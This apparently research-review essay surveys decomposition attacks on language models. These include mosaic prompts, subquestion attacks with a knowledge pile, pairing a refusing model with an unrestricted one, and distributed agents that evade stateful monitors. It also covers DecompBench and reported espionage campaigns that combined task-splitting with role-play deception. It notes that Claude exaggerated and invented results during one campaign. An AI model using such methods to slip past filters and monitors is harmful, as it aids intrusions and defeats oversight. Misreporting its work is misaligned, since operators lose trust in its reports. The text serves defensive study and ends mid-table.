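Mosaic prompts, which Glukhov and colleagues named in *LLM Censorship*, combine permissible answers from separate conversations. *LLM Censorship* mentions a precedent in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where robots that may not harm people each perform an innocent-looking act, and the acts together poison someone.

### Mosaic prompts

The argument starts from compositionality, a principle from the philosophy of language: the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and on how they fit together. Write $w$ for a forbidden text, $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for its parts, and $S$ for the structure that joins them. Then

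$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n).$$

In the three-piece task, the parts are A, B and C, and the structure $S$ is the knowledge of how to combine them. The attacker supplies $S$, so it never passes through the provider's filter.

Any text can be split this way. In the extreme case the parts are single letters, which a provider could not forbid without making the model useless. But a user who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text, so he learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the attack therefore rests on a strong assumption, that the attacker knows both $S$ and which permissible requests will produce the parts.

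The attack is useful when an attacker can easily learn the structure of the answer but would struggle to produce the parts. A programmer may know which components a program needs but be unable to write two of them. Someone who doesn't know the components cannot start. He might get the structure from the model itself, as Glukhov and colleagues suggest, but only if the provider also permits a description of how the parts fit together. They conclude that the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

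Glukhov and colleagues point out that checking combinations of answers in advance could be impractical even for a service that gives only answers from a pre-approved list, because there could be too many combinations. A list of 1,000 answers contains about 166 million sets of three and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ sets of seven, which is the median number of requests in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues.

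In *Position*, a revised version of the argument, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) stress that the attacker can spread the requests over conversations, user accounts or publicly available models. They say this makes it impossible to track the wider context, but that is true only when the provider cannot link the requests. They also note that other researchers had already used the approach, without naming it, to produce phishing material cheaply.

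A separate result in the 2023 paper concerns single answers. If a model can encrypt its answer so that only the user can decrypt it, a filter cannot determine from the text whether the answer is permissible.

### Leaving the splitting to a model

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, the 2024 paper that the first section drew on for its definition of a jailbreak, describes an attack that takes less work from the attacker, because a language model finds the pieces of the answer and works out how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues use a small model that the attacker controls and a larger victim model. The victim model has more knowledge, and has filters on its inputs and outputs.

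The attack runs in rounds. The attacker gives his own model the forbidden question $q$, and it proposes a few subquestions whose answers would help. Each has to make sense by itself, because the victim model receives it in a fresh conversation. For a subquestion $q_i$, the attacker gets back

$$r_i = M_{\text{out}}\big(\text{Victim}(M_{\text{in}}(q_i))\big),$$

where $M_{\text{in}}$ and $M_{\text{out}}$ are the two filters. If a filter blocks the exchange, the attacker gets nothing for that subquestion. Otherwise his model extracts whatever bears on $q$ and adds it to a collection $h$, which the paper calls the knowledge pile. After the last round, the attacker's model reads $q$ together with $h$ and infers an answer. No filter of the provider's ever checks that answer, since the attacker's own model writes it.

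Multiple rounds let later subquestions depend on earlier answers. If the answer about A reveals that B has to be of a particular kind, the attacker's model can generate a question about that kind in the next round. The attacker therefore doesn't need the whole structure in advance, but his model must still identify what is missing and interpret the answers.

A missing piece also hinders inference less than assembly. A program that needs A, B and C does not run without C, but an attacker may be able to answer a question from A and B alone, or at least make a much better guess. Blocking one subquestion in six therefore weakens an inference attack without necessarily stopping it.

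Researchers used question decomposition for other purposes before it was adapted for attacks. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed that asking a model subquestions in separate contexts can make its stated reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reaches its answers. Glukhov and colleagues later adapted some of that project's worked examples to show their attacking model how to split a question.

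### Two kinds of adversary

Glukhov and colleagues use this attack to distinguish two aims an attacker can have. A security adversary wants the victim model to produce a particular kind of forbidden output, and succeeds when it does. Jailbreaks serve this aim, and so do prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model reads. The all-or-nothing score from the first section fits this aim because it depends only on what the model wrote.

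An inferential adversary starts with some degree of belief in each possible answer to a question $q$ and wins by becoming more confident in a forbidden conclusion, whatever the victim model wrote. His score therefore depends on his prior beliefs as well as on the model. The same three answers may greatly increase one attacker's confidence but have no effect on another who already knows the material.

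The scores can also differ in the other direction. A jailbroken model may write something that a judge counts as forbidden but that is too vague or wrong to help anyone. The security adversary then succeeds even though the inferential adversary gains nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues count payload splitting as a jailbreak, although its name suggests decomposition. The attacker breaks up the sensitive words of a forbidden request, so that an input filter may not recognise them, and has the model reassemble them and respond. This splits the wording of the request but not the task, so the model still produces the forbidden answer in one piece, and an accurate output filter would block it.

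### Measuring what leaked

The score for an inferential adversary compares his probability for the correct answer before the attack, $p_{\text{before}}$, with his probability once he has the knowledge pile, $p_{\text{after}}$. The obvious measure, the logarithm of $p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}}$, is flawed because it gives the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. Both are ninefold, but the second attacker still gives the correct answer less than a 1% chance.

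Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply by the final probability and call the result impermissible information leakage:

$$\text{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \, \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

With natural logarithms, $\log 9$ is about 2.197, so the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores $0.9 \times 2.197 \approx 1.98$, and the rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores $0.009 \times 2.197 \approx 0.02$.

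The score excludes what the attacker already knew. If he starts with a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer, even reaching certainty scores only $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.11. If the victim model's answers mislead him and lower that probability, the score is negative. When a question has several forbidden answers, as an open request for code would, the general version sums the same expression over all of them.

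Suppose a question has four options and the attacker starts with a probability of 0.25 for the right one. The answer about A raises it to 0.4, the answer about B to 0.6, and the answer about C to 0.95. Scored separately, the three steps come to 0.19, 0.24 and 0.44, which add up to 0.87. But the attack as a whole scores $0.95 \times \log(0.95/0.25) \approx 1.27$. The logarithms add up, but the score for the whole attack weights all three by the final probability of 0.95, while the separate scores weight the first two by 0.4 and 0.6. The leakage in one run of an attack therefore has to be calculated from all the answers together.

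Some answers also help an attacker only when combined. Suppose the correct option depends only on whether two facts agree, with an even chance either way. An attacker who knows one fact still has a 0.5 probability of choosing correctly, so the leakage is zero. Knowing both raises the probability to 1, for a leakage of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound on the total leakage over many answers, which a provider can enforce only by making answers less useful to honest users.

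### The experiment

Glukhov and colleagues took their questions from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They kept only the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. The victim model, Llama 3.1 70B, had Llama Guard 3 on its inputs and outputs and a smaller model checking its inputs for jailbreaks. Asking it any of these questions directly would therefore have triggered Llama Guard 3.

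The attacker was a small model, either Mistral 7B, which had no safety training, or Llama 3.1 8B, which did. Each attack had two rounds of three subquestions. The researchers read the attacker's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answer options and left out questions on which it was already nearly certain. They ran the attack five times on each remaining question.

For comparison, they adapted PAIR, a jailbreak that rewrites its prompt after each failure, and measured its leakage the same way. The table gives the average leakage and the average number of filter flags per attack.

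| Attacker's model | Subject | Leakage: decomposition | Leakage: PAIR | p-value of the difference | Flags: decomposition | Flags: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

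Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, but the difference with the Mistral attacker on chemistry could easily be due to chance. The biology figure of 0.95 is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22.

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm in its leakage measure. If it is the natural logarithm, the average leakage of 0.95 corresponds to the attacker's probability for the right answer rising from 0.25 to about 0.81 on a question, and PAIR's 0.43 corresponds to a rise from 0.25 to about 0.55. With base 2, the end points would be 0.67 and 0.47. The average does not describe a typical question, because correcting a confident mistake produces a very high score. In one example that Glukhov and colleagues published later, the attacker began with 10% on the right answer and 84% on a wrong one, and ended with 98.5% on the right one, a leakage of 2.25 in natural logarithms.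 In a set of 35 questions, a handful like this could account for much of the average.

The flag counts are low for attacks of about six queries. If the provider had closed accounts at the first flag, it would have caught at most 34% of the decomposition attacks in the biology test with the Mistral attacker, and at most 3% with the Llama attacker. These are upper limits because the share of attacks with at least one flag cannot exceed the average number of flags per attack. The filters did flag some subquestions or their answers, so not every piece was acceptable on its own, but the attacks continued without those answers.

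Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR did worse because its prompt must get past the filters while also drawing a clear answer to a question that the filters exist to block. Decomposition can gain a little information from every exchange. This explanation is plausible, but the test also suited decomposition. Both attacks had a small budget of queries, whereas the paper that introduced PAIR has "twenty queries" in its title. PAIR also usually aims to produce a forbidden output rather than to change the attacker's beliefs.

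### The larger version

The published version of the paper, from 2025, repeats the experiment on a larger scale, with four victim models and three attackers. Glukhov and colleagues selected 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security, using a second safety classifier, ShieldGemma, alongside Llama Guard. They also added ShieldGemma to the victim's filters. They reported a success rate that is easier to interpret, the percentage of questions the attacker first got wrong that it got right after the attack. Decomposition again did better than PAIR on average, and filters flagged it less often.

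One of the victim models had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove selected knowledge. Its score had fallen from 82% to 44% on the WMDP biology questions and from 56% to 30% on the computer security questions. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Glukhov and colleagues report that decomposition attacks maintained their performance even against this model.

The unlearning was probably not thorough. If it had been, the result would be striking, because it would mean that a model can fail the protected question and still supply the pieces. But the researchers lacked the resources to tune the procedure and borrowed its settings from another model. They also applied it only to biology and computer security material, and the model's chemistry score fell only from 64% to 54%. The model therefore still had most of the knowledge that an attacker asking about chemistry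 would need.

The attack did worse in computer security and chemistry than in biology, and Glukhov and colleagues think two problems may explain why. Many of the computer security questions were about a particular piece of code. The attacker's model often left the code out of its subquestions, and the victim model replied that it had nothing to look at. Some chemistry questions were about a single fact that no set of easier questions leads to. In one published case, the attacker's model only reworded the original question. A better attacking model would include the code, but it still could not split a single fact, so a filter on single questions remains useful for that kind of knowledge.

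All the models date from 2024, and the attacking models were small even for that year. It isn't clear whether the figures would be higher or lower today. A stronger attacking model starts with more knowledge, which leaves less for the victim model to add, but it also generates better questions, and Glukhov and colleagues expected open models to improve at generating them.

### Multiple choice as a substitute for capability

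Multiple-choice questions make leakage measurable because the attacker can assign a probability to each answer on a short list. The list also shows the attacker what to ask about. In the example where the attacker went from 10% to 98.5%, each of its three subquestions was about one of the four options. Someone with a real project has no such list, so he faces the full difficulty acknowledged in the 2023 paper, which is knowing which pieces to request.

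Right answers also don't amount to a capability. A person who can pick the correct option about a laboratory procedure may be unable to carry it out, because real tasks take many steps, equipment and practice, and a mistake at one step can spoil the rest. The probability that a small model assigns to an option measures only whether the model would now choose correctly, which is probably necessary for misuse in many cases but far from sufficient.

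It is also unclear how dangerous the answers were. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts did not regard the WMDP questions as explicitly dangerous knowledge. The experiment counted the questions as forbidden because safety classifiers flagged them, and classifiers make mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can get around a filter by breaking a question into parts, but much weaker evidence that doing so brings the attacker closer to causing harm.

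Some of the attacker's improvement might come from splitting the question rather than from the victim's answers, since models often do better on a hard question when they work through it in steps. Comparing beliefs before and after the attack cannot separate the two effects. One could test this by having the small model answer its own subquestions.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* provides indirect evidence that decomposition helps attackers by getting around refusals, rather than by being a better way to solve problems in general. Its attacks became more accurate as they used more subquestions, but when the strong model was willing to answer the original question directly, splitting it made the results worse. The researchers attribute the gain to uplift from the strong model's answers, meaning how much better the attacker does with them than without them. They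 also made an attacking model better at splitting harmful questions by training it on 700 decompositions that a stronger model had written for benign exam questions.

Instead of using multiple-choice questions, an evaluation can ask for a complete answer and have someone judge how useful it is. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) does this for 600 harmful goals. Each goal is split into five neutrally worded subquestions, so each victim model receives 3,000 queries. An attacker's model combines the five answers into one final response. Four language models then compare the final responses from two victims, without knowing which victim was used for which, and choose the response that gives more practical help towards the goal. Both victims receive the same subquestions, so differences in how well the attacker splits the goals cannot affect the result.

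Open-ended answers are closer to what an attacker would want, and nothing in the question hints at the solution. But when a language model judges how much practical help an answer gives, its judgment is subjective and may favor longer or more confident text. A comparison between two victim models also has no equivalent of $p_{\text{before}}$. It can rank them by how much they help, but both may have added very little to what the attacker's model could have written alone.

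## Dividing a task between models and between agents

An attacker with only one capable model has to divide a task into pieces that the model will accept. Many forbidden tasks can't be divided this way. Some parts may be difficult but harmless, while another is easy but openly malicious, and the model will refuse that part however the attacker words it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that the attacker can still finish such a task by using a second model. He sends the difficult parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the malicious part to a weak model that does not refuse.

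Both models look safe when a developer tests them separately, because the capable model could do the whole task but refuses, and the weak model complies but gets the difficult parts wrong. The attacker can also run the weak model on their own computer, since many such models are free to download, and can remove any refusals with further training. No provider's filter then checks the request for C or the finished result.

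### Why the attacker needs limits

Jones and colleagues define the attack formally. The attacker has a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and a test $r$ for the output he wants, where $r(o) = 1$ if the output $o$ has the malicious property and $r(o) = 0$ if it does not. Before round $n$, he holds a transcript of the earlier rounds,

$$\tau = \{(m_1, x_1, o_1), \dots, (m_{n-1}, x_{n-1}, o_{n-1})\},$$

which lists the model he used in each round, his prompt and the model's output. His strategy is a function that chooses the next prompt and the model to send it to:

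$$a(\mathcal{M}, \tau, r) = (x_n, m_n).$$

The adversary wins if $r(o_n) = 1$ within $N$ rounds and fails otherwise. When $\mathcal{M}$ contains a single model, or copies of one, the definition reduces to ordinary misuse of that model.

This attack, unlike a mosaic attack, ends with a model writing something forbidden. A judge who read every model's outputs would notice, but the provider of the capable model can read only its own model's outputs, all of which are permissible.

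The definition is useful only if the attacker's abilities are limited. An attacker who could write the malicious output without help could ask any model to copy it. The copy would satisfy $r$, so the attack would count as a success even though the model had contributed nothing. Jones and colleagues argue that limits are realistic in two situations. An attacker who wants to automate misuse has to fix one strategy in advance and cannot work on each task by hand, and an attacker may want something that no human could produce. Their experiments mainly test automation, where a person decides once how to divide a type of task and the models then work through hundreds of examples without further help.

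### Adding a flaw to working code

In the main experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote 100 programming questions and three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 test cases. The attacker asked a Claude 3 model for a sound program, without mentioning the flaw, and then had a weak model add the flaw to it. A case counted as a success if GPT-4 judged that the program worked as written and contained the flaw.

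Jones and colleagues also tested each model alone. They asked for the flawed program in a single prompt, and separately gave one model both steps of the divided task to check whether any gain came from combining models or only from splitting the work. Claude 3 Opus scored 0% in both tests. The table gives the results for the weak models.

| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, two steps | Editing Claude 3 Opus's program |
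|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The clearest case is Llama 2 70B, which reached 43% when combined with Claude 3 Opus, although neither model managed more than about 3% alone. Using one model for both steps did little for Llama 2 70B and made Mistral 7B and Mixtral worse, so splitting the work does not explain the improvement.

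Mistral 7B and Mixtral are exceptions to the claim that each model is safe alone. They already succeeded about a quarter of the time from a single prompt, so an attacker who had them needed Claude less. Adding Claude still doubled Mistral 7B's success rate. Mixtral's rate rose by only six percentage points, which could be chance, because its rates with and without Claude each have a standard error of more than 2.5 points.

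Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk will grow as both weak and capable models improve, but the evidence for this is mixed. Llama 2 70B did far better than the smaller Llama 2 models, but the choice of capable model made little difference to its score. It scored 39.0% when it edited programs from Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, and 42.7% with Opus. Mixtral did worse in combination than Mistral 7B, although it is larger. Also, if the weak model improves enough, the attacker no longer needs the capable one.

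GPT-4's grading is the least reliable part of the study. Jones and colleagues had 12,000 outputs to grade and could not afford security experts for all of them, and some of the researchers found it hard to judge the programs without a model's help. GPT-4 might, for example, have been more likely to rate a program as working if Claude had written most of it. But the grading would have to be heavily biased to turn a 3% success rate into 43%, and nobody had tuned the attack to get high grades from GPT-4.

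A second experiment avoids the problem because the researchers graded the outputs themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing how each was produced. The attacker wanted realistic nude images of people in described scenes. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model that refuses such requests, drew the scene with the people clothed, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older downloadable model, then edited the picture to make them nude. For scenes in unrealistic settings, neither model alone succeeded more than 2% of the time, while the pair succeeded 30% of the time. For people doing yoga on a beach, the pair succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 12% for Stable Diffusion alone in two steps.

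### Worked examples in place of pieces

In these experiments, a person has to work out how to divide the task. Jones and colleagues also had the weak model do this. Given a malicious programming task, the weak model generated three related but harmless tasks. The capable model solved those, and the weak model then attempted the original task using the three solutions as examples.

On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5% with help from Claude 3 Opus. Mistral 7B's rose from 2.3% to 5.4%, a difference too small to be strong evidence. Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet refused at least 96% of these tasks when asked directly. In another test, pairs of models wrote tweets meant to turn particular people against a politician. The combination again did better than either model alone, but GPT-4 simulated the people, so the result is weak evidence about real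 voters.

The gains are smaller than in the vulnerable-code study, but this method creates a different problem for a provider. The capable model's answers need not be parts of the forbidden program, only examples of similar programs for the weak model to learn from. A monitor that searched an account's history for parts of the forbidden program might find none, because the attacker had asked the capable model only for related tasks and used his own model for the forbidden one.

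Jones and colleagues tried only mild jailbreaks on Claude and suspect that stronger ones would have worked for some tasks, so their experiments do not show that combining models is the best way to misuse a capable model. They argue that the method would work even with a model that nobody could jailbreak, because it does not depend on jailbreaks. A developer also cannot establish that a model is safe by testing it only before release, because a new model from another company may supply an ability that an attacker was missing. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use.

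All the models in the study are now old. Later experiments with much stronger models confirm that delegation helps an attacker whose own model is weak, but show that it may add nothing when that model is strong.

### When the pieces are actions

These later experiments use agents. An agent can change files, databases and other software, so a piece of the task may be an action instead of an answer. Action A may produce something that B uses, and B may prepare a system for C. The pieces then combine in the system they act on, and the attacker doesn't have to collect three texts and join them. If one action fails, the chain usually stops there, as a program does when it lacks a piece.

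*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes what its researchers believe is the first general attack of this kind in the academic literature. They built it to test a monitor that groups related requests from different accounts. A supervising agent, which the attacker controls and the provider never sees, receives the whole task. It hands out narrow assignments, each presented as ordinary software engineering, to worker agents that the provider can see. Each worker starts with a fresh context. The workers' results go into a database, where the supervisor can combine them and decide what to assign next.

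The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model from OpenAI, and the workers were GPT-5.2, a stronger model that OpenAI runs as a service. The tasks were ten hard exercises from Cybench, a public collection of security puzzles in which the solver has to recover a hidden string. The supervisor solved none of them alone. When it could start ten workers, it solved 36.7% with disguised assignments and 40.0% with plain ones. The difference is a third of one exercise, so the disguise reduced the attacker's success only slightly, though a test on ten exercises could easily miss a moderate reduction.

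The supervisor solved 20.0% of the exercises with twenty workers, slightly less than the 23.3% it solved with three. The researchers do not say why the rate fell, but a weak supervisor may lose track of so many partial results.

The result depends on the supervisor being weak. When the researchers replaced it with GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5 solved 90% of the exercises alone. It also solved 90% when it delegated disguised assignments to GPT-5.2, and 100% when it delegated plain ones. An attacker with GLM-5 would therefore gain at most one exercise in ten by using GPT-5.2, and the provider could monitor his requests. This is why Sun and colleagues exclude tasks that the attacker's own model can do. As downloadable models improve, attackers can do more tasks without sending requests to a provider, so providers' safeguards apply only to the harder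 tasks that remain.

A standard monitor caught only about a fifth of attacks whose steps were spread across contexts. These attacks could take more than twice as many actions before detection as attacks within one context. On average, the monitor stopped single-context attacks as the attacker was gaining access to the system, but an attacker who spread out the steps could carry out essentially the entire exploit before being detected.

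GPT-5.2's refusals do not seem to have been the main obstacle. On a partly different set of twelve Cybench exercises, it solved 44.4% when asked directly. Many providers allow such exercises, but the researchers treated them as forbidden to have something realistic to monitor. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well an attacker can hide from a monitor than of how he would fare against a model that refuses.

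The same twelve exercises also show how much the way a task is split matters. Here the weak model divided the task within a single conversation with GPT-5.2, and the researchers ran each exercise three times.

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 44.4% |
| Weak model passes on the whole task | 41.7% |
| Weak model splits the task in advance | 27.8% |
| Weak model chooses each step after seeing the last result | 63.9% |

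A fixed plan was worse than no plan because the weak model could not predict what the later steps would need. Choosing the steps one at a time did better than GPT-5.2 working directly. The researchers infer that the decomposition itself helps. That is possible, but the gap between 44.4% and 63.9% is seven runs out of 36, on exercises they chose to measure uplift. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, splitting a question made the results worse when the strong model would answer it directly. Security puzzles may differ because each step reveals what to try next.

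### DecompBench

The goal in a security puzzle is to find a single hidden string, but a real attacker may want something more complicated, such as a set of changes to a company's records. *Hidden in Plain Sight* introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks that an agent can carry out in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and a chat system. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with evidence.

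Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav wanted tasks that divide naturally. They criticize other benchmarks for splitting harmful tasks that were written as single requests, which can leave subtasks that still look suspicious or that no attacker would bother with. They began with 335 harmless elementary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. Then they wrote 101 attack outlines by hand. Each outline is a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show which other steps' results each step needs. Software filled in the steps with suitable actions, and GPT-4o turned each completed graph into a request that states only the final goal.

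Some harmless actions became harmful again once the details were filled in. For example, adding a row to a table is routine, but adding a particular false row may be harmful. GPT-4o therefore wrote a separate list of subtasks for each request, designed so that no subtask contained both an action and the detail that makes it harmful. The agent forgets each conversation before the next begins, so stored files carry the harmful details between conversations, and the effect of a routine-looking instruction can depend on something saved in an earlier one.

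The 253 tasks produced 1,522 subtasks, about six per task. Three safety classifiers, each shown one subtask at a time, labeled 96.5% to 97.3% of them benign. A human annotator who checked 150 subtasks agreed with each classifier at least 94% of the time. The classifiers could stop a larger share of attacks than of subtasks, because an attack needs every subtask to pass. A classifier that flags 3% of the subtasks would raise about 46 flags across the 253 tasks, so it could interrupt at most 18% of the attacks.

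The researchers gave each of seven models the tasks first as single requests and then as separate subtasks. They counted a refusal if the agent declined the request or any of its subtasks, and a success only if every required change had taken place in the simulated company.

| Model | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
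| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven models refused nearly every task when given it whole, but completed between 43% and 68% of the same tasks when given them in pieces. The grading is fairly reliable. About three quarters of the checks used fixed rules, such as whether a database had a new row. GPT-4o helped grade the rest, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample.

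The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed fewer split tasks than the same companies' small, cheap models. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav read the agents' work and attribute this to overthinking, but refusals also played a part. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks than GPT-5-mini, and its refusal rate was 11 points higher. Claude Opus 5 completed 25 points fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, and its refusal rate was 8 points higher. Refusals could therefore account for over half of the gap between the OpenAI models and about a third of the gap between the Anthropic ones. The newer models do seem to notice a problem more often, though each was tested only once and they still did not refuse about five in six split tasks.

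In 68% to 97% of the split tasks that a model failed, it had tried to do the work but made a mistake unrelated to safety, such as sending a malformed command or misreading a value from an earlier step. In 57% of these cases for GPT-5-mini, the first mistake came in the last third of the subtasks. An attacker who watched the results could often correct such a mistake and continue. The subtasks in DecompBench were planned in advance, which was the less successful way of splitting tasks in the Cybench test. An attacker who adapted the subtasks along the way would therefore probably do better than the table suggests.

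Other features of the design make the attack look stronger than it would be against tasks in general. The researchers built every task so that it could be split. They also ran three of the models on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier set of 365 existing tasks that its makers had spread over several turns. Splitting raised the success rate on these tasks by only 13 to 21 percentage points, partly because the models refused fewer of the whole tasks than in DecompBench and completed about 30% of them, which left less to gain. The models also refused more of the split tasks than in DecompBench.

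The researchers also checked that an attacker would need the capable model. They gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, and it completed none of them, though it refused none. But an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak by 2026 standards. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, completed 15.7% of the tasks from a single request. GLM-5.3 is also downloadable and far more capable. GLM-5.3 refused 90% of the whole tasks, but an attacker can train a downloadable model not to refuse. Nobody has reported how many DecompBench tasks such a model would complete without help once its refusals were removed. If the number is large, those tasks still show that agents can be fooled, but an attacker would have little reason to do it.

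### The espionage campaign of 2025

Experiments cannot show whether real attackers divide their work like this. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. It attributes the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored attackers. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

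The operators chose the targets and built a framework that ran many instances of Claude at once. The framework divided each intrusion into technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and gave them to separate agents without revealing their purpose. It tracked progress and collected the results in sessions over several days. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for instance to approve an attack on a weakness Claude had found. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes.

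The operators had to deceive Claude as well as split up the task to get it to cooperate. Anthropic says that "the key was role-play": the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Testing whether a password works is a normal part of both a security check and a break-in, and the difference is whether the system's owner has agreed. Claude could not see this from the conversation itself, and the operators lied about it. The campaign was therefore partly a decomposition attack and partly a jailbreak, and Anthropic gives no figures separating the two.

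The campaign also differed from the laboratory attack in who divided the task. In the Cybench experiment, the supervisor was the attacker's own model, outside the provider's view. Anthropic describes Claude as the system that divided the attacks into tasks and directed other instances of Claude, although it also mentions orchestration software that the operators had written. If a Claude instance assigned the tasks, its transcript would have contained much more of the plan than any worker's did, and a monitor reading it would have had a better chance of detecting the attack.

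According to Anthropic, the operators' sustained activity exposed them. At its peak, they sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could do. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. Anthropic therefore detected the campaign from the volume of traffic rather than from any single request, and did so after the intrusions had begun.

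Parts of this account warrant caution. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other security teams check the story against their own records. It said it based the 80% to 90% figure on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain the calculation. A day after publication, it corrected its summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. Anthropic also sells the model and recommends it for defence in the same document, so it has an interest in how capable the model appears.

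Anthropic's own findings also suggest that the attack was less autonomous than it seemed. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Its share of the useful work may therefore have been smaller than its share of the total. These errors cast little doubt on the splitting of the task, which did not require much skill from Claude.

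### Cases from 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Publicly available software now provides much of the framework that the 2025 group had to build. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, and this time Anthropic published technical traces for several of them.

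One group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided exploring and exploiting networks among many agents running in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could continue where an earlier one stopped. They broke into an education company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

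Anthropic describes this division of labour as a way to work faster and does not claim that it was meant to hide anything. Ordinary programmers also divide large jobs among agents to save time, so a provider cannot treat splitting as suspicious in itself. An attacker who splits a task for speed may also conceal it without intending to.

In another case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. He tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14. He paid for none of the computing because he used stolen API keys belonging to other customers. An API key is a code that identifies a paying customer's software to the service. His software switched between the keys, which mixed his requests with those of their owners. This is worse for the provider than a set of new accounts, because the requests it could link through each key included an innocent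 customer's and only a fraction of the attacker's.

Several other groups in the report also used stolen keys. One obtained a supplier's keys, switched its own operations over to them, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

These cases are a poor guide to how common such attacks are, because Anthropic selected the most notable ones. It also notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic's broader analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 concludes that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. But this sample also includes only people who were caught, and attackers who divide their work well are less likely to be caught.

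The published cases contain little direct evidence of attackers dividing tasks the way Jones and colleagues studied, giving the innocent parts to a capable model and the rest to an unrestricted one. The French-speaking activist used agents to check findings from different AI models, but Anthropic does not say which models did what. Its investigators can see only the requests that reach Claude. If an attacker sent Claude only difficult, harmless programming questions and kept the malicious step on his own computer, those requests would look like a programmer's.

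## How to label harm and state a threat model when every message is acceptable

A developer who wants a monitor to recognise attacks needs labelled examples to train it, or at least to test it. In an ordinary jailbreak, the developer labels the forbidden answer. A decomposition attack may contain no forbidden answer, so the developer must first decide what to label.

### Four levels of label

The table shows the correct labels for four ways the same three requests, for A, B and C, can reach a service. In the first three rows, one attacker sends all three requests. In the last row, three employees share a company account, each asks for one piece for a separate project, and nobody combines the answers.

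| Who asks, and from where | Each message | Each conversation | Each account | Each party that combines answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
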